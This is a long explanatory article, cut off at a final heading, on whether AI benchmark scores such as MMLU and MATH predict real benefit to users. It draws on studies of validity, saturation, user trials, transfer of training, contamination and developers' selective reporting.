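# Whether strong benchmark performance indicates that AI systems benefit users

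## What benchmarks measure and what it means for a user to benefit

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers look at the scores when they choose one. People disagree about whether a higher score means that a model's users end up better off, because most benchmarks test the model by itself. In ordinary use, someone with a medical worry or a late tax return types in part of the problem, reads the reply, decides how much of it to believe, and then acts on it or doesn't.

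### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. The phenomenon is what the designers want to know about, the task stands in for it, and the metric scores the answers.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is meant to measure broad academic and professional knowledge through a very long multiple-choice exam. Students gathered its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options per question. One medical question describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid cancer surgery in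 which the surgeon tied off several vessels in his neck. The model has to pick the vessel whose damage explains the low calcium.

In the original procedure, the prompt names the subject, may include up to five solved examples, and ends with the word "Answer:". A program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing would get about 25%. People without special training, recruited on an online work platform, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using real exam results where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere.

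MATH followed about six months later and requires the model to produce its own answer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and kept 5,000 of them for testing. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven. The model may write out its reasoning, but it must put the final answer in a marked box. A program checks whether that answer matches the reference answer, allowing for trivial differences such as 0.5 against 1/2. The reasoning isn't graded, so a model gets full marks for a correct answer reached by muddled reasoning and none for a clear explanation with a slip in the last line.

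For a rough human comparison, the same researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

Models have since surpassed those scores. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reports that leading models score at or above the human baseline on MMLU and at or near it on AIME, one of the competitions that supplied MATH with its hardest problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, leading models scored above 87%, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

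### Scores at a model launch

Companies have largely moved on to newer tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement from September 2026, prominently reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and describes the model as one that "saturates" the test. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, covers coding, computer use, office work, cybersecurity, scientific research and robotics, and includes a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 table uses RiemannBench for mathematics, with scores from 65.6% to 76.0% across five models. None of the three companies' tables has a row for MMLU or MATH.

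Older tests fall out of use because they stop separating the best models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions that OpenAI still reports, Astra and five other models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest scores observed on it. The paper measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference expected from chance in which questions were included. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 (well separated) to 1 (bunched together).

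Suppose the best model scores 91% and the fifth-best 89% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions. Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of the test size to reduce its influence, so the test counts as if it had about 119 questions. The standard error of the gap is then about 3.9 points, R (the gap divided by its standard error) is about 0.51, and the index is about 0.77, which they class as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined show high or very high saturation. The exact count depends on using the square root. When they used the full test size instead, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the benchmarks' order from least to most saturated barely changed.

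Saturation, when many models score near the maximum on a benchmark, can be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the benchmark is valid, saturation may simply mean that AI can now do the task. But the scores then give a customer little help in choosing among those models.

The conditions behind launch scores also differ somewhat from everyday use. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting and warns that its research set-up may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise reports results at the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. None of the three companies' tables shows how people did with the model's help. This is normal, since most widely used benchmarks involve no people, as Stanford HAI observes.

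### AI-alone, user-alone and user-AI scores

The benchmark table published at a model's launch reports the AI-alone score, which is how well the model does when given the whole task with no human user. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a study that turned MMLU questions into conversations between people and chatbots, compares this score with two others. The user-alone score is how well people do on the same task without the AI, and the user-AI score is how well they do when they can use it.

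AI-alone and user-AI scores can differ on the same questions because the model receives different input. In a benchmark, it gets the full text of the question and usually every answer option. A person may paraphrase the question, leave something out of the first message, or rely on something mentioned earlier. The person may also catch a mistake in the model's reasoning, so user-AI scores can be higher or lower than AI-alone scores.

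Uplift is the user-AI score minus the score of comparable people without the AI. It can be negative, although the word suggests an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents other uses of the term. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for the help that AI might give to people planning harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model.

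"Without the AI" also needs to be defined, because uplift over a search engine is a different quantity from uplift over pen and paper. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, the comparison group in these studies often keeps basic internet access, and search engines increasingly have AI built in.

In a hypothetical example, people score 50 on a set of questions when they answer alone. Model A scores 90 alone, and people using it score 70. Model B scores 65 alone, and people using it also score 65.

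| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone score | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| User-AI score | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| User-alone score | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Uplift | 20 | 15 | 5 |

A customer who saw only the AI-alone scores would expect Model A to have a large advantage, but its users score just 5 points higher. (With two real models, Chang and colleagues found that a 25-point gap shrank to 9 or 5 points, depending on whether people first tried the question themselves.) The gap in uplift equals the gap in user-AI scores whenever both models share one user-alone score, here 50, because the same number is subtracted from both. The user-alone score is therefore essential for deciding whether either model is worth using, but not for deciding which is better for users. If people had scored 72 on their own, Model A's users, still at 70, would have an uplift of −2.

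### Four claims about scores and benefit

Someone who says that a benchmark score indicates benefit may be making any of four claims.

1. The score predicts the level users reach. If a model scores 90, people working with it will score about 90.
2. Scores rank models by usefulness. People do better with the higher-scoring model.
3. The difference between two models' scores predicts the size of the difference between their users.
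4. A high score means that users do better with the model than they would without it.

In the invented example, claim 1 is right for Model B but off by 20 points for Model A. Claim 2 holds. Claim 3 fails because the gap between the models shrank from 25 points to 5. Claim 4 holds for both models, but only because people working alone scored 50, which nobody could have worked out from the models' own scores.

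The claims also differ in strength. If claim 1 held for every model, claims 2 and 3 would follow, but claim 3 could hold without claim 1. If users always scored 20 points below their model, for example, users of A and B would score 70 and 45. The 25-point difference would remain, but every forecast of the level would be wrong, and Model B's users would do worse than people with no AI. Claim 2 is the weakest claim about differences between models because it requires only the right order. However, it applies only when the benchmark ranks the models, and a saturated benchmark barely ranks the leading ones.

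### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this kind of problem when testing people. Reasoning ability, unlike height, cannot be measured directly, and social scientists call such a quantity a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs too, and traces the idea of construct validity to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

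A university admissions test meant to measure reasoning has construct validity to the degree that it measures reasoning rather than something else, such as reading speed or the quality of the applicant's tutor. It has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast a later outcome that matters, such as university grades. The university can check predictive validity by comparing scores with later grades. The evidence for construct validity is less direct. Scores should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and much less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

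A test can have one kind of validity without much of the other. For example, a reasoning test that mainly reflects good schooling might predict grades quite well but measure reasoning poorly. Even an excellent measure of reasoning will predict grades poorly in a course where they depend mostly on attendance.

AI benchmarks can have weak construct validity, meaning that they don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to test. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Students take AIME without a calculator, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve similar problems with larger numbers. Of the benchmark papers in their review, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world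 tasks.

Claims 1 to 3, which concern the level users reach, the order of models and the distance between them, are about predictive validity, meaning how well benchmark scores predict users' results. Better construct validity would not settle them. Even if MATH perfectly measured how well a model solves problems, its scores could still predict users' results poorly, because those results also depend on what the users do.

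### What a randomized trial adds

Claim 4, that people do better with the model than without it, compares the same people at the same moment with and without the AI, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose a company finds that employees who use an AI model get more done than those who don't. The model may have helped, but it may also be that the keenest employees took it up first, or that the company reorganised their department in the same month. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the AI and who goes into a control group without it. Chance tends to spread keenness and skill evenly across the two groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI, within a margin of error that shrinks as the groups grow.

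A benchmark measures a model's answers, while a trial measures people's results. But members of a trial's control group may use a chatbot at home, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns, which weakens the comparison between groups. The developer may also update the model halfway through the trial.

The finding is also narrower than a headline might suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that a sound claim should name the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the outcome, the period, and the size and uncertainty of the effect. For the invented Model A, such a claim might be that among adults answering these questions in a one-hour session, access to the model raised the average score by 20 points, give or take 4, compared with web search alone. Another trial would be needed to show whether the model would help nurses as much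 over a year.

### What "benefit" can refer to

A trial's designers still have to choose what to measure, and "benefit" can mean at least three things. One is satisfaction, meaning that people liked the help or would choose it again. Arena, a public site that ranks models by people's votes, comes closest to measuring this. Another is a better result now, such as a correct answer or a finished piece of work, which the user-AI score measures. The third is greater ability later, which researchers can measure by testing people after they no longer have the AI. People disagree about which of these should count, and one can improve without the others. A student who lets a chatbot draft an essay may enjoy the experience and hand in a better essay, but write no better than before in an exam without it.

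## The view that higher scores mean more help for users

The case for treating benchmark scores as a sign of usefulness is like the case for choosing an accountant who passed the professional exams, even though the exams involve no clients. A model can't give users knowledge it doesn't have. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which suggests a general ability that should also help with problems no test contains. When researchers randomly assign different models to workers, newer and larger models save them more time. As models take on whole tasks, the result depends less on the user and more on the ability that benchmarks measure.

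### What a model has to know

A medical student might ask a chatbot why a patient's calcium fell after thyroid surgery. A model that would pick the wrong blood vessel on MMLU can't give the right explanation, however clearly it writes. A low score in a subject is therefore a good reason not to rely on a model for it.

High scores are weaker evidence, because the student may still leave out the surgery or disbelieve the right explanation. The model's knowledge is necessary here but not sufficient, and other requests don't require it because the user already has the knowledge. For example, a surgeon who wants a letter to a patient shortened doesn't need the chatbot to know the anatomy.

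Beyond some point, more knowledge also stops helping with a particular job. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is no reason to expect it to write better letters, unless skill at mathematics comes with other skills.

### A general ability across benchmarks

Among the skills that benchmarks test, it largely does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, using 1,324 scores. They gave each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is then

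1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This formula traces an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To anchor the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high effort, has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

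On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on one capability number per model accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But the method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, and doesn't test this. Ho and colleagues accept that the assumption isn't strictly true, since some models are better at code and others at images.

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these numbers. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, but a customer is usually choosing among models released within a few months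 of each other, which different benchmarks may well rank differently.

For users, the reason benchmark scores rise together matters more than how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. If the world is deep, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at, say, noticing that a user has misunderstood the question. If it is contingent, that skill will improve only when a developer works on it, and developers have less reason to work on skills that no prominent benchmark measures.

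Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A general component accounts for about half the variation in Epoch AI's data, and a weaker second component distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding. Other analyses disagree on the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single general factor and another that found three.

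The general factor also depends on which benchmarks are used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks often lack realism and that their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Their formula also bears on claim 3, that the gap between two models' scores predicts the gap between their users' results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 10 points apart on WinoGrande, but on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, the formula would put them at about 40% and 66%, with the same difference in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally* says that a small step in score can be "a giant leap in capability", or the opposite. The size of a score gap therefore says little about the benefit to users until someone has checked it against their results.

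### Rankings that survive when scores do not

A customer choosing between two models does not need to know how much better one is, provided the benchmark ranks them correctly. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, argues that benchmarks have historically been good for ranking models. He makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and in a book of the same title.

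Hardt's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark from the 2010s in which programs label photographs. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, as Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*. Other researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise concludes that ImageNet is better evidence of how models rank than of their error rates elsewhere.

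This supports claim 2, that people do better with the higher-scoring model. It doesn't support claim 1, about the level users reach, because the level changed on the new test. It also doesn't support claim 4, that people do better with the model than without it. Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass, which can show a developer the right direction but doesn't show that a system is ready for use.

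Hardt says that the stable model rankings of the ImageNet era don't extend to the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models. Developers train on different and often secret data, so one model may score higher because its training included more questions like those on the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking also causes problems. For example, adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

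Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how practice affects model rankings. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of pairs (ignoring ties). When they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. Tau for the two mathematics benchmarks, which one might expect to agree already, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with a method that needs no separate training data.

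These results suggest that a common ability exists beneath the uneven preparation. They are most useful to a company that plans to train a model further. Chatbot users get the model as released, with its uneven preparation, and the rankings of released models agreed only modestly. Zhang and colleagues also lacked the computing power to include the largest models.

The new setting in all these studies was another test, and none of them checked whether the models' ranking matched the ranking of their users' results. Hardt doesn't claim that the two rankings would match, and acknowledges in the abstract of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that there are many reasons why things don't transfer well from benchmarks to the real world. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as considering benchmarks fundamentally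 broken but fixable.

### Benchmark scores and human ratings

Human ratings are closer to users' experience than benchmark scores are. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with human ratings of chat answers. Paid raters saw conversations with one of Meta's Llama 2 Chat models and with GPT-3.5 side by side, and marked which they preferred on a seven-point scale. At least three people judged each of more than 13,000 comparisons. The topics ranged from factual questions and code to how to make minestrone soup.

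Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. However, ratings for safety and for how models handled attempts to draw out dishonest or harmful answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance, which includes everyday requests such as making a note to a neighbour sound friendlier, had no clear relationship with most benchmarks.

The study covered four models from one family, which differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each correlation uses only four data points, and any two measures that improve with size will correlate across these models, even if they have little to do with each other. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the results may not generalise to other models. The correlations would be more informative if they also held among current models of similar size from competing companies.

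The ratings are also limited evidence of benefit. The raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had no problem of their own to solve and would not be harmed by a convincing mistake. Their preferences reflect satisfaction more than better results, although people may be more willing to use an answer they like.

### Workers given different models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested the link between better models and better work more directly by having professionals do paid tasks with randomly assigned models. For the first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided, to measure their skill, and then five more with one of 13 language models or, in the control group, with no AI. Three experienced translators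 graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a bonus.

Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part in the second experiment (Merali, 2025), which again used 13 models and a control group. Their tasks included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and evaluating contracts with suppliers. A grade of 5 or more out of 7 raised their pay from $15 to $30.

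Merali compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved per tenfold increase in compute | 12.3% | about 6%, but could be chance |
| Change in grade per tenfold increase in compute | +0.25 points | no detectable change (analysis and writing tasks) |

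The results for translators support the view well. Better models made them faster and improved their work, and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1% for each tenfold increase in model compute. But the gains depended heavily on the user. Translators who were slow on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while fast ones saved only 4.9%. Merali notes that the tasks were short and that the models' compute varied by only a little over a factor of 100.

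The second experiment did not clearly show that more compute saved time. If compute made no difference, chance alone would produce a saving at least as large as the one observed about 31% of the time. The saving by release date was clearer, at roughly 8% less time for each year of model progress. On average, access to a model raised grades from 3.32 to 3.91 and increased base earnings per minute, which reflect speed, by 81%. These gains support claim 4 for the workers and tasks studied.

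The grades are harder to reconcile with the view. Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, under the same grading scheme, which in effect made a small benchmark out of the users' own tasks. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best model averaged above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, with no detectable difference between those using different models.

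With the weakest models, which scored between about 3.3 and 3.7 alone, people and AI together did better than either did separately, so users can score higher than the model they work with. With the strongest models, which scored between about 5 and 6 alone, people handed in worse work than the model would have produced without them. The models' own scores therefore did not predict how good users' work would be or which models' users would do better.

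Merali suggests that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and that they settle for a fixed standard. Deliberate settling would be a little puzzling, since an average unedited answer from one of the strongest models would have earned the bonus. People may not have recognised that the model's answer was better than theirs. They may also have described only part of the task and received a worse answer than the model gave when working alone. Translators can paste in the whole text, which might explain why quality did rise in the first experiment. The flat line is also imprecise, because splitting 500 people evenly across 13 models and a control group would leave about 36 in each.

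In both experiments, Merali related users' results to the models' training compute and release dates, not to their benchmark scores. Compute is a reasonable but rough proxy for scores. Capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, but by their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, so a newer model can outscore one that took more compute to train. Random error of this kind would tend to hide a link between scores and productivity, so the true link could be stronger than Merali's figures suggest. Release dates could instead make the link look stronger than it is, because newer models may also reply faster or lay out their answers better, which would save users time in ways that a benchmark doesn't measure.

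### When the model does the whole task

If people using the strongest models hand in worse work than the models produce alone, one response is to leave more of the work to the model. When a user hands over a complete task and accepts the result unchanged, the AI-alone score on that task is also the user-AI score, so claim 1 is true almost by definition. This argument may be the most promising part of the view, since companies increasingly sell models as agents that carry out long tasks, and benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index grade finished projects.

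Merali's second experiment offers little support for this view so far. The gains were smallest on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks with tools, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Merali cautions that participants had ordinary chatbots with limited access to tools, so the result probably understates what current agents can do. People now give this kind of work to other systems.

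Even with better agents, users would still have to describe the task and decide whether to accept the result. A manager who forgets to mention the budget may get a competent plan that the company can't afford, though this is less likely if the system prompts for missing details. The most relevant scores are those for complete tasks like the user's own, and a high score on MMLU or competition mathematics is only indirect evidence of performance on such tasks.

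## The view that scores leave out too much to show benefit

Critics of benchmarks accept that a chatbot can't pass on knowledge it lacks, but they doubt that a score shows how capable a model is or how much people will benefit from using it. They argue that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, that gains on one kind of task may not carry over to others, that scores rise when developers optimize for them, and that the most accurate model may not be the best one to work with. These arguments rest on different evidence and challenge different claims.

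### Benchmarks that don't measure what they name

A reasoning benchmark may mostly test reading, arithmetic or the ability to put an answer in the right format. Bean and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind in their review of 445 benchmarks. To select them, they screened 46,114 papers presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, first with a keyword search, then with a language model, and finally with checks by 29 specialists.

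For each benchmark, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the designers wanted to measure, where they got the tasks, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers. Their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the review's percentages are approximate.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" often are. At least 27% drew on questions that were easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest had little help telling whether one model's lead was due to chance. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison a user would most want to see.

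Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability being tested, test only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked questions, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's relevance. They apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more doubtful that it tests logical reasoning, since a model can also fail by misreading the question or making an arithmetic error.

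Faulty scoring can also distort a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has models fix problems in real software and then runs tests on the results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends using a different benchmark. OpenAI had audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem might score only 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the faulty tests could soon keep scores from rising even if models improved.

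Tests of agents are also hard to interpret. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. Even within the kinds of work the benchmarks cover, tasks vary so much in complexity that it is hard to tell from a score what an agent can do.

The best reply is that Bean and colleagues examined how researchers design and justify benchmarks, not how well the scores predict anything. A benchmark with weak construct validity can still predict other outcomes. Ho and colleagues also gave each model a single capability number that accounts for most of the variation in scores, which would be surprising if every benchmark mainly measured something unique to it. However, the benchmarks may share something narrower than their names suggest, perhaps skill at well-posed questions with one right answer.

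If the argument is right, a score does not show even the model's own level on the named ability, so claim 1, that a score predicts the level users reach, is false. Claim 3, about the size of the difference between models, fails wherever flaws narrow the gaps between scores. Claim 4, that people do better with the model than without it, loses some of its support. Claim 2, about the order of models, could still hold if the flaws affect every model alike.

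### Gains in mathematics that don't carry over

Developers like mathematics benchmarks because a program can check the answers, but most people want other things from a chatbot. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. They used three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, medicine and coding), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

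The training method predicted this better than the model's size or design. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself and receives a reward for correct answers. To compare the methods fairly, Huan and colleagues used each one to train a separate copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They took the solutions for imitation from a larger model and kept only those with the right final answer.

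| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Someone choosing between the two trained models by their mathematics scores would see a difference of 4 points and miss a difference of almost 28 points on a test of following instructions. On that test, the model trained by imitation fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.0. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. In mathematics, reinforcement learning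 mostly affected logical words such as "but" and "so".

Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which is a model's average relative gain on another group of tasks divided by its average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, the index on tasks needing little reasoning is +29.3. But most of that comes from one conversational benchmark, on which the model's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. It gained less than a point on following instructions, so the training seems to have preserved that skill more than improved it.

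More recent evidence on transfer is mixed. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the model Olmo 3 on variations of questions from half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, but its accuracy on a benchmark of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. That is weak evidence against transfer, because 28% is close to what guessing would achieve and the puzzles may have been too hard. In programming, similar training raised accuracy on a related benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

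A defender of benchmarks can answer that poor transfer is a fault of one training method, and that developers can use the other. This is a good answer for developers, but it helps customers less, because they can't tell from a mathematics score how well the model will do on other tasks. They would need to see scores on tasks closer to their own.

This argument would defeat claims 2 and 3 whenever the user needs help with a different kind of task than the benchmark tests. After its training, the imitating model scored 22 points higher in mathematics but was a worse choice for anyone who wanted it to follow instructions. The argument would not affect any of the four claims for people whose work resembles the test.

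### Scores that become targets

A school can raise its exam results by teaching the subject better, but also by drilling pupils on past papers or entering only those it expects to do well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". AI developers can similarly raise benchmark scores by training models on test questions, which often happens by accident, or by publishing only their best results.

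Test questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. A program that collects web pages for training may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers may add practice sets that resemble the test, and some deliberately include test questions. People also copy new benchmarks across the web so quickly that developers struggle to keep them out of training data, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Outsiders can rarely rule contamination out. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect it.

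Olmo 3's training data are public, which is unusual, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search them for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test question asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing. They found such duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and for 75.9% of the CodeForces competition problems. The true CodeForces figure is probably higher, since the search covered only 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

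To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote four variations on each of 125 MuSR questions and mixed these 500 examples with 9,500 ordinary ones. This gave each question about as many duplicates as they estimated a typical MBPP question had in the Olmo data. They trained three small models on the mix and tested them on the other 125 questions, which had no added duplicates. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training.

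Spiesberger and colleagues concede that shallow learning may matter little in practice if developers train models on all the common tasks, and they don't conclude that progress on benchmarks is illusory. Someone who needs a program to flatten a list gets working code whether or not the model learned it from a near copy. The higher score is misleading mainly for people with less common problems.

Selective reporting is like a school entering only its best pupils for an exam. *GardenBench* (2026) points out the simplest form, in which a company publishes only the benchmarks on which its model does well. Singh and colleagues documented another form on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

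Choosing the best result raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but that doesn't affect this calculation. The problem wasn't limited to votes. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

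Ho and colleagues provide the best evidence that these practices haven't distorted the overall results much. If developers were successfully targeting the benchmarks they report, their models should appear more capable on those than on others. Ho and colleagues compared 9 benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with 10 that none had, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, where one unit is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Chance could easily have produced that difference.

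Inflation of 0.12 units is too small to explain the progress from one generation of models to the next. But it equals about two months of progress, enough to reverse the ranking of two competing models released in the same season. The average could also hide a large distortion in one company's scores, and questions from the unreported benchmarks may have leaked too.

Leaked questions and selective reporting would therefore defeat claims 1 and 3, which depend on the actual numbers. They would also defeat claim 2 for closely matched models, but probably not for models a generation apart.

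### When the most accurate model is not the best partner

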